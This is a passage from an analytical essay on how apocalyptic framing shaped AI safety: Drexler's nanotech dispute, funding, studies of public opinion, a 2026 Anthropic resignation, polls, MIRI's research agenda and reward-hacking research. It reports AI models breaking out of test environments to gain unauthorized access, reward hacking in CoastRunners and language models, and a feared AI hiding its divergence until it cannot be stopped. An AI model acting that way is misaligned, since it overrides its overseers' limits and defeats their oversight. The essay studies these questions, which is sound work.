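The religious label played only a small part in this. The cargo cult comparison came before the new law, but Smalley's case rested on chemistry and on the fear that Drexler was frightening the public. *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (Jones, 2008) came out five years after the law, too late to have influenced it. Jones, a physicist, wrote on his blog that the article had "ended up with" that title, which suggests that an editor chose it. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*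 pointed out that the magazine's contents page also said the tiny robots "violate the laws of physics", while the article's own subtitle said only that they would be "more bio than bot". Jones's disagreement with Drexler was narrower than the title and contents page implied. In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones thought gray goo very unlikely but expected that radical nanotechnology could still do a great deal of good.

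Drexler's supporters adapted their message. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nanobots Not Needed* said that modern plans for molecular manufacturing did not involve runaway nanobots, and blamed science fiction for the confusion. Drexler himself eventually changed fields, and in 2019 he published a long report at Bostrom's institute in Oxford on how to make superintelligence safe.

His exclusion doesn't prove that he was wrong. The study that Congress had ordered, published in 2006, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such machines might achieve, and it recommended experiments. But his case has suffered more from the fact that no one has built an assembler in the forty years since *Engines of Creation* than from any label.

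### Why AI safety kept its place

AI safety could have gone the same way. It had a self-taught founder, a frightening scenario and mainstream researchers who wanted to get on with their work. One difference was money from people who already believed the warnings. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute used Musk's donation to fund 37 research teams, many of them at universities. Open Philanthropy later paid some undergraduate leaders of AI safety groups up to $80,000 a year, according to Canopy Forum, and a cryptocurrency billionaire gave the Future of Life Institute $665 million. This funding limited how much a hostile grant panel could hurt the field. It also made the field look to outsiders like a community paying its own members to agree with it, which is much of May's complaint.

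Money alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Drexler's ideas also had a rich backer, a software entrepreneur who founded Zyvex in 1997 to develop an assembler, but the company ended up selling other things. AI safety researchers had the advantage of working machines. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about superintelligence, published early work on RLHF, which was later used to train ChatGPT to respond politely. Once companies had built a business on the method, few peer reviewers could dismiss it as theology.

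AI companies also hired safety researchers, while nanotechnology firms had no reason to hire people who worried about gray goo. An engineer who disagrees with a safety researcher at the same company may still think them foolish, but finds it harder to say that they aren't really in the field.

The endorsements came after the field already had money, jobs and journals that would print its work, so they can't explain how it survived. A Nobel laureate had opposed Drexler, whereas AI safety gained one as a supporter when Hinton won the physics prize in 2024. Bengio also supports the warnings, which leaves LeCun in the minority among the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award. Hinton's and Bengio's support does help explain why calling the field fringe stopped working. Critics have changed their complaint accordingly. In 2026 the linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, objected to "how expertise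 is being constructed in this news cycle".

Gebru used to be able to ignore people who thought AI might end the world. In the Truthdig discussion, she said that they were now at the forefront of the field's funding and that she felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

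## What apocalyptic warnings do to public opinion and trust

Gebru complains that people who fear the end of the world keep her from doing her job. Many critics also think that stories about extinction make the public care less about the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. A week later The Washington Post quoted critics who thought such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risk in public. Political scientists have since tested whether extinction stories distract people from these harms.

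### Extinction headlines and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential risk. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the style would be the same whatever the subject.

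The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, about the same as one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

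The distraction claim predicts that the same headlines should lower people's ratings of present harms. The table gives the change in those ratings.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

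Only the 0.42-point drop supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It was large enough to deserve some attention, but the third experiment had more participants and found a slight rise. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of 0.4 points among similar people is unlikely. Its participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

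In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or". This is a fair conclusion about worry, since a person can worry about two things at once, but news space and Senate hearings are limited. Critics who say that extinction talk takes up journalists' space or researchers' grants are making a different claim, and asking newspaper readers how worried they are can't settle it. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines right after people read them, and years of such headlines might have a different effect.

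### Changing the words and keeping the claim

Unlike Hoes and Gilardi, who varied what the headlines claimed, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) kept the claim the same and varied the wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They tested language that makes AI sound human, not religious language. They prepared two versions of neutral articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. In one version, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". In the first half of 2026, 718 Americans each read one set of articles and answered questions about AI before and afterwards.

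The wording made little or no difference. With the results for the two technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risk, including a passage that compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons and warned that time was running out. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second, meaning the data fit a real change that many times better than no change. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size.

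The Doomsday result is weaker than the rest of the study because Hou and colleagues only compared these readers' answers before and after reading the packet, without a control group. The questions about safety testing were different the second time, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the drop in confidence might have come from the new questions. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's views about humans losing control of AI, even though that is a main concern of most extinction warnings.

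Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That seems right for the style they tested, at least over a single sitting. It may not hold for talk of demons and raptures, because readers are more likely to notice when an article describes engineers as summoning a demon than when it describes a model as thinking.

None of the studies described here measured how religious wording affects trust when the claim stays the same. Hou and colleagues found few controlled experiments on how language affects people's views of AI, and the two recent ones they describe tested human-like and trust-related wording. An experiment on religious wording may exist elsewhere, but without one, people who say that talk of demons has or hasn't reduced public trust in AI safety are relying on their own impressions.

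### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. About 180 people came. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matches the answers that 89 of them gave before and after the event.

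The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the change, because respondents chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up one range.

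The people who changed their minds were mostly those who had heard least about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

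These results are only weak evidence that the experts saw flaws in the talk. Only two of the ten changed their answers, both downward, and two people who changed their minds at random would both move down one time in four. The experts had also presumably heard most of the arguments already, so they would have had little reason to change their answers, however good the arguments were.

The audience was far from typical. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question in a 2023 survey, though that question did not assume that companies went ahead unimpeded. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are likely to be worried already, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous. Soares also helped write the paper about the effect of his talk. Most importantly, no comparison group heard a good speaker argue that AI is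 safe. Such a talk might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction.

In the same survey, the share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Audience members could agree without having to act, so their answers are weak evidence of what they did afterward.

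### The weakest of six themes

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closer to measuring action. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find which messages would make them most likely to act on AI, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary survey lets them rate everything as very important.

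The jobs theme did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

These scores are relative, so the extinction messages' last place means only that people usually preferred other messages. The extinction messages may still have had an effect, and they didn't necessarily put people off. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its score a lot. Without a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, the mental health theme would have scored about average. Three messages also can't fairly represent all the ways to warn about extinction. Nobody measured whether the messages led to action, such as petitions or phone calls. Jobs won the message test and mattered a great deal to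 people in focus groups, but those people rarely connected their own job worries with political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They admit having no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. They want the public to demand regulation and they take extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to do poorly, although the result suits the change of strategy they recommend.

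They also remark that people in AI safety are unusual because warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. If so, the warnings that drew many researchers to the field may work poorly on everybody else, and researchers who judge them by their own reaction will overestimate their effect.

### Worry, priority, action and trust

The four studies measured different things, so their findings are more compatible than they first appear. After reading a warning, a woman might think extinction is more likely but still worry more about her son's job. She might sign a petition about jobs but not one about superintelligence, and she might suspect that the person who warned her was trying to sell her something.

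The headlines, the Doomsday packet and the Harvard talk all increased some kind of concern about AI, by varying amounts. But extinction messaging did badly in the message test, which measured priorities and willingness to act. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports only the ratings.

None of the four studies measured whether the warnings changed people's trust in the person giving them. This gap is serious because most of the argument over religious language is about credibility. A warning could both frighten people and damage the speaker's reputation, and these experiments would have recorded only the fear.

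### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The largest natural test of an extinction warning so far began on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Announcing his resignation on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". He also said many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but were more frightened in private.

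Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 150 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which had roughly one million. Views are a poor measure of persuasion because they include repeat views and views by people who scrolled past or thought Coxon was foolish.

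Coxon and Hubinger made an extreme claim in plain words, and none of the posts quoted in these reports used religious imagery. The religious vocabulary came from other people. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such warnings "millenarian narratives" and found the usual story about AI "thick with theological overtones". Critics can evidently compare a warning to religion because of its claim alone, even when the wording is plain.

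### Whistleblower, salesman or hoaxer

Journalists and politicians reacted very differently to Coxon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called him a whistleblower in its headline. The word suggests that he had exposed hidden wrongdoing, but he mainly revealed how frightened his colleagues were. Axios had pointed out the day after his post that outsiders cannot check warnings this vague.

Other people thought the warnings were hype, and that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, which made this plausible. Coxon answered that he had given up his shares and so had nothing to gain from a higher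 valuation. This is a good answer for him, but it doesn't cover the people who stayed. Still, a company that wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to have its head of alignment science announce that it had no plan. The writer Cal Newport considered Hubinger's post worse than advertising, in a piece titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

Politicians responded faster than they had to earlier resignations. Within about two days, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British member of parliament proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development of AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. Within a week, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all urged a slowdown. On September 14, by contrast, President Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", the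 Associated Press reported. He has also resisted slowing development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

Coxon deserves only part of the credit for this. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to support ways to pace AI development. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also issued warnings days before Coxon resigned.

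Lichtenberg offers two further explanations for the post's success. One is anger about data centers. Polls in early 2026 recorded majority opposition to them for the first time, and by September 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. The other is an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they hear it repeatedly. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea, point out that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

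The data center explanation counts against the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Lennard argued that executives were talking about extinction at a suspiciously convenient moment, when people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. But if Lichtenberg is right, anger about present harms helped the extinction warning gain an audience. The two concerns may have strengthened each other, at least for a few weeks. This would also fit Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation of why messages about jobs and children succeed, because an electricity bill brings AI into people's own lives. Lennard could still be right about the executives, who may prefer to be questioned about superintelligence rather than their water use.

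### The polls before and after

If Coxon's warning had transformed public opinion, polls taken afterwards should look very different from earlier ones. Several pollsters asked during 2026 whether AI was moving too fast. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) report the earlier results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the later one, from a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

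| Poll | When | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, registered voters | Early 2026 | About 60% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28 | 64% | 8% |

The September figure is almost the same as February's and lower than May's. The pollsters worded their questions differently, and Pew also let people say they weren't sure, so small differences mean little. But these polls show no sign of a large jump. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before they heard of Coxon.

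The question is also a blunt one. Someone who thought AI was moving too fast in May because of jobs, and thought so in September because of extinction, would have given the same answer both times. Polls about extinction itself would be more useful, and there were several that September:

- About 63% of Americans feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). On the same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gave a figure of about two-thirds for people who saw a moderate risk. These may well be reports of the same poll.
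- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.
- Most people wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

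These numbers are high, but without answers to the same question from August, we can't tell how much of the worry was new. Another Quinnipiac poll, published in March, had already found that trust in AI was low and that people were more concerned than excited about it.

The clearest change is a widening gap between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The partisan gap over the speed of AI also seems to have widened. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%.

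Perhaps Trump's dismissal reassured some Republicans, or the two pollsters reached different Republicans. Liberals' fear of extinction could have grown at any time in the three years. To isolate the effects of Coxon's post and Trump's remark, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people the same question just before the post, just after it, and again after the remark. Even so, more than half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast two weeks after Trump had called the worst fears about it a hoax.

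The AP-NORC poll also helps explain why extinction can do well in polls but badly in message tests. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. They could rate both goals highly because they didn't have to choose between them. When Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose, jobs won easily. The poll is also modest evidence against the distraction claim, since concern for workers was about as common as concern about control less than three weeks after the most widely seen extinction warning yet.

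People who want the government to control AI don't have much confidence in the politicians who would do it. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. These figures measure trust in politicians, and don't show whether people who distrust both parties also distrust Coxon.

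## Which research problems were prioritized

Warnings of extinction may have influenced both public opinion and researchers' choice of problems. A researcher who expects one decisive event will look for different solutions from one who expects a long series of accidents. The clearest case is MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute. It spent about two decades trying to find a solution before such an event.

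### One chance to get it right

Five steps lead from the expectation of a decisive event to a choice of research problem:

1. A machine will one day become far more capable than people, so quickly that nobody can intervene.
2. If its goals are wrong at that point, it will kill everyone or take control for good, and nobody will get to correct the mistake.
3. The method for giving it the right goals must therefore work the first time.
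4. Researchers must find that method before the machine exists. They can't experiment on a machine that doesn't exist, so they have to rely on theory.
5. A theory that explains how to control such a machine might also help a careless group build one, so researchers should keep some of their results secret.

A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. Many engineers would reject the fourth, since they routinely learn about large machines by testing small ones. That method works for AI only if the dangerous behavior appears in systems too weak to do much harm.

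None of these steps requires religious belief, and engineers in other fields reason similarly. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers must show what a system will never do, whereas most AI researchers try to show what it can do. Commercial aviation has a comparable target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

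Testing alone can't show that a system meets such a standard. If a system gets through n independent trials without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and confirming the aviation target would take about three billion flight hours without one. Aircraft makers therefore combine tests of individual parts with analysis of how the parts could fail together. Navaie offers aviation only as an analogy, because nobody has comparable failure data for AI.

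### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky called the solution Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. In 2004 he proposed a way to specify those goals, which he named coherent extrapolated volition. Programmers would tell the machine to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and to act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky distrusted the alternative of giving the machine a list of moral rules, because the programmers' moral mistakes would last as long as the machine did.

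This was an odd problem to work on in 2004, when no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog. It becomes urgent only if a machine will soon be able to impose its answer on everyone. Designers of a less powerful machine can settle for goals that are good enough and revise them later.

The expected speed of the event also made something close to mathematical proof seem necessary. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that would rewrite its own code many times. If each rewrite has probability p of preserving the machine's goals, and the rewrites are independent, the goals survive n rewrites with probability pⁿ. When p is 99%, they survive a hundred rewrites only about 37% of the time. For them to survive 99% of the time, p would have to be about 99.99%, which is very hard to establish by testing. The calculation assumes that nobody checks the machine between rewrites, so it depends on the first of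 the five steps.

### Karnofsky's objections

The best-known early criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and took the subject seriously. GiveWell (2010) had already told readers that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors. GiveWell (2011) published a conversation between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a machine down if it behaved abnormally. He admitted that such tools were hard to value so far in advance, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

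In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built its machine and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its Friendliness. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. Switching the machine on, he wrote, would mean "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who pointed out that cryptographers have had decades of practice at proving systems secure and still find that a proof is wrong or proves the wrong thing.

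The argument is effective because it starts from the premise that there may be no second chance. If the first attempt has to work, and first attempts at complicated things rarely do, people shouldn't build that kind of machine at all.

Karnofsky's alternative was to build tools instead of agents. Both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action and its likely results and lets them decide. Google Maps acts as a tool when it suggests a route. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software worked this way, and that a very intelligent tool could help people solve the rest of the problem through safe experiments.

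The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser later replied that a tool able to plan would have its own dangers. For example, a plan for curing a disease might have millions of consequences, and the program would have to choose which to display. A user who can't check the plan is trusting the program almost as much as if it had acted by itself.

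Events since 2012 have supported both sides. The early language models behind ChatGPT were closer to Karnofsky's tools than to the institute's Friendly AI, and researchers have learned a great deal by experimenting on them. But companies then turned the models into agents, because agents are more useful. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. MIRI now campaigns to halt AI development, which is fairly close to that remedy.

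### Agent foundations and closed research

The institute had been slow to write down its problems in a form that outsiders could work on. Speaking with Karnofsky in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps first on Facebook. A formal agenda on "agent foundations" followed in 2014. According to an excerpt in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, the rationale was that early theoretical work would make it easier to align smarter-than-human systems later.

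One of the problems, called the Löbian obstacle, concerns a machine that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that an action is safe. Suppose the machine wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Before approving it, the machine must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe, so it has to trust proofs in T. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out:

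If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ.

If T is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The machine can approve only successors that reason in a weaker system, and after enough generations they would be too weak to be useful.

The Löbian obstacle is real mathematics, and it would matter for a machine that rewrote itself by proving theorems, but nobody has built one. Developers train today's systems instead, and it isn't clear that anyone can learn much about those systems from the obstacle.

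MIRI's *2018 update* defends such work as "deconfusion". Nate Soares, by then the institute's director, explained this as learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He wrote that even the best mathematicians of 1700 talked nonsense about infinity, but a modern student can avoid it by learning concepts that Georg Cantor and others developed later. He also mentioned Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages of notes with intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in three lines. Faraday's example supports Karnofsky's view at least as much as Soares's, since Faraday got his intuitions from years of experiments.

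By 2018 Soares thought haste was essential, and he wrote about humanity's "collective deadline". MIRI had begun to build software to test its ideas. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. MIRI didn't intend to share the technical details anytime soon. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy covered its research overall.

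MIRI's main worry was that an insight into aligning powerful systems might help somebody build one sooner. Such secrecy has respectable precedents, since American physicists withheld papers on nuclear fission in 1940. OpenAI also predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. But MIRI was cautious even about work with no obvious use. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and involved no practical engineering.

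Secrecy made MIRI's progress even harder to judge. Soares admitted that people already had to assess it mostly through abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations to support them. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the policy would at least show other researchers what happens when a group keeps its research secret. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the new line of research had largely failed. Outsiders still can't tell whether the ideas were bad or just needed more time.

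The last of the five steps is the easiest to reject. Navaie starts from the same premise, that some failures must never happen even once, and concludes that alignment researchers should be more open than other scientists. Navaie's proposed code would let them withhold dangerous details but have outsiders check their claims. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main result. With so few papers sampled, the true share of alignment papers that cite one could still be as high as 28%.

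In 2024 MIRI shifted its effort from research to policy and public outreach. It still expected a decisive event but no longer expected to have a solution ready in time, so it began asking governments to prevent the event. A supportive reader of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* thought the shift made sense, because if alignment work cannot go faster, progress in AI has to go slower, but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could adapt.

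### From an open letter to a list of problems

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities for AI. It called for systems that are "robust and beneficial" and mentioned "potential pitfalls", but not extinction. Thousands of people signed, including leading researchers at universities and companies. An accompanying document by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark covered topics ranging from unemployment and legal liability to the control of superintelligence.

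Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research less than three months after comparing AI development to summoning a demon. Nearly 300 teams applied, and that July the institute awarded about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 of them. The winning projects included work on learning people's preferences by observing them, getting AI systems to explain their decisions, and autonomous weapons. MIRI also received a grant.

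Some of MIRI's own problems reached academics this way. In a guide for applicants, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged the priorities document and thanked Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda. A computer scientist could now pick a topic from a long list and get paid to study it without believing in the Singularity. Musk's fear of a demon thus led him to fund a lot of research that nobody would have called apocalyptic.

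*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes how the fear of extinction became value alignment, the technical problem of whether a machine's programmed objective matches what people want. Researchers borrowed tools from economics and game theory. In one approach, a machine observes a person's behavior and infers the goal that would explain it. Andrus and colleagues found similar translations in neighboring fields, where concern about inequality became mathematical criteria for fairness and concern about accidents became guarantees about how a robot will move. They think researchers in all of these fields lose sight of the social problem once they have a formal one, which would mean that AI safety's apocalyptic origins aren't the cause.

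Researchers largely left the fear of extinction out of their technical writing. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed five AI safety agendas from 2014 to 2018, including MIRI's, but wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. They suggested as reasons that most relevant work also applies to smaller problems, which are easier to explain, and that computer scientists rarely wrote about the possible harms of their inventions. They also suggested that the idea's early popularity in science fiction, which journalists kept drawing on, put some academics off. This last reason is rare testimony from inside the field that science fiction imagery affected what researchers were willing to write, though Critch and Krueger present it only as a possibility.

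The most influential of those agendas was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016. They included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked with MIRI on mathematical logic. They acknowledged the debate over superintelligence but thought that extreme scenarios could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Most of their examples concerned a cleaning robot:

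- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers up a mess instead of cleaning it.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn what its owner wants although the owner can't check everything it does.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office prove dangerous on a factory floor.

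### Making an apocalyptic worry measurable

The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied why so many American cancer researchers took up the same approach in the late 1970s and 1980s. Scientists need what she calls "doable" problems, which they can solve with the money, equipment, skills and time they have. One tumor virologist told her that funders would reject anyone who told them not to expect progress within five years.

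In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Fujimura argues that the molecular biological approach to cancer spread because it combined a theory with standard techniques for manipulating DNA, which many different laboratories could use to test the theory. The theory was that normal genes can turn into cancer genes, called oncogenes. The National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Fujimura writes that by 1984 researchers were adopting the approach mainly because so many others had.

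"Concrete Problems" gave ordinary machine learning researchers problems they could start on with the methods they already used. MIRI's agenda was not doable in this sense. Soares wrote that before 2018 the only way the institute knew to speed up its research was to add a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician.

Research on reward hacking gives an old worry a more precise definition. Norbert Wiener used tales of magic that grants wishes too literally to illustrate the worry that a machine would do what its makers asked for instead of what they wanted. In a laboratory, researchers can write R for the reward they programmed and U for what they want. Reward hacking occurs when a system increases R in a way that leaves U unchanged or lowers it. If researchers can measure both, they can plot one against the other.

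In late 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, all at OpenAI, measured the same effect in language models. People rate too few answers to guide all of a model's training, so developers train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. The experimenters used one large rating model to stand in for human judges, which supplied U, and trained smaller models to imitate it, which supplied R. They then had a language model write many answers and kept the one with the highest R. As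 they chose from more answers, R kept rising, but U rose and then fell. The curve followed a simple formula:

U(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the model from its original behavior, and α and β are constants that depend on the rating models. U peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimizing further makes the answers worse. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, U peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Larger imitation models generally allowed more optimization before the decline.

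An idea from stories about genies could now be measured and plotted as a curve, which other laboratories could try to reproduce and improve. But the experiment leaves out the feature that made the original worry apocalyptic. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could see U falling and stop. In the scenario that MIRI fears, nobody notices in time, or the system hides the difference until it is too powerful to stop. The curve is good evidence that optimizing an imperfect goal can backfire, but it isn't evidence about whether people would be able to stop and try again.

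### What the published papers are about

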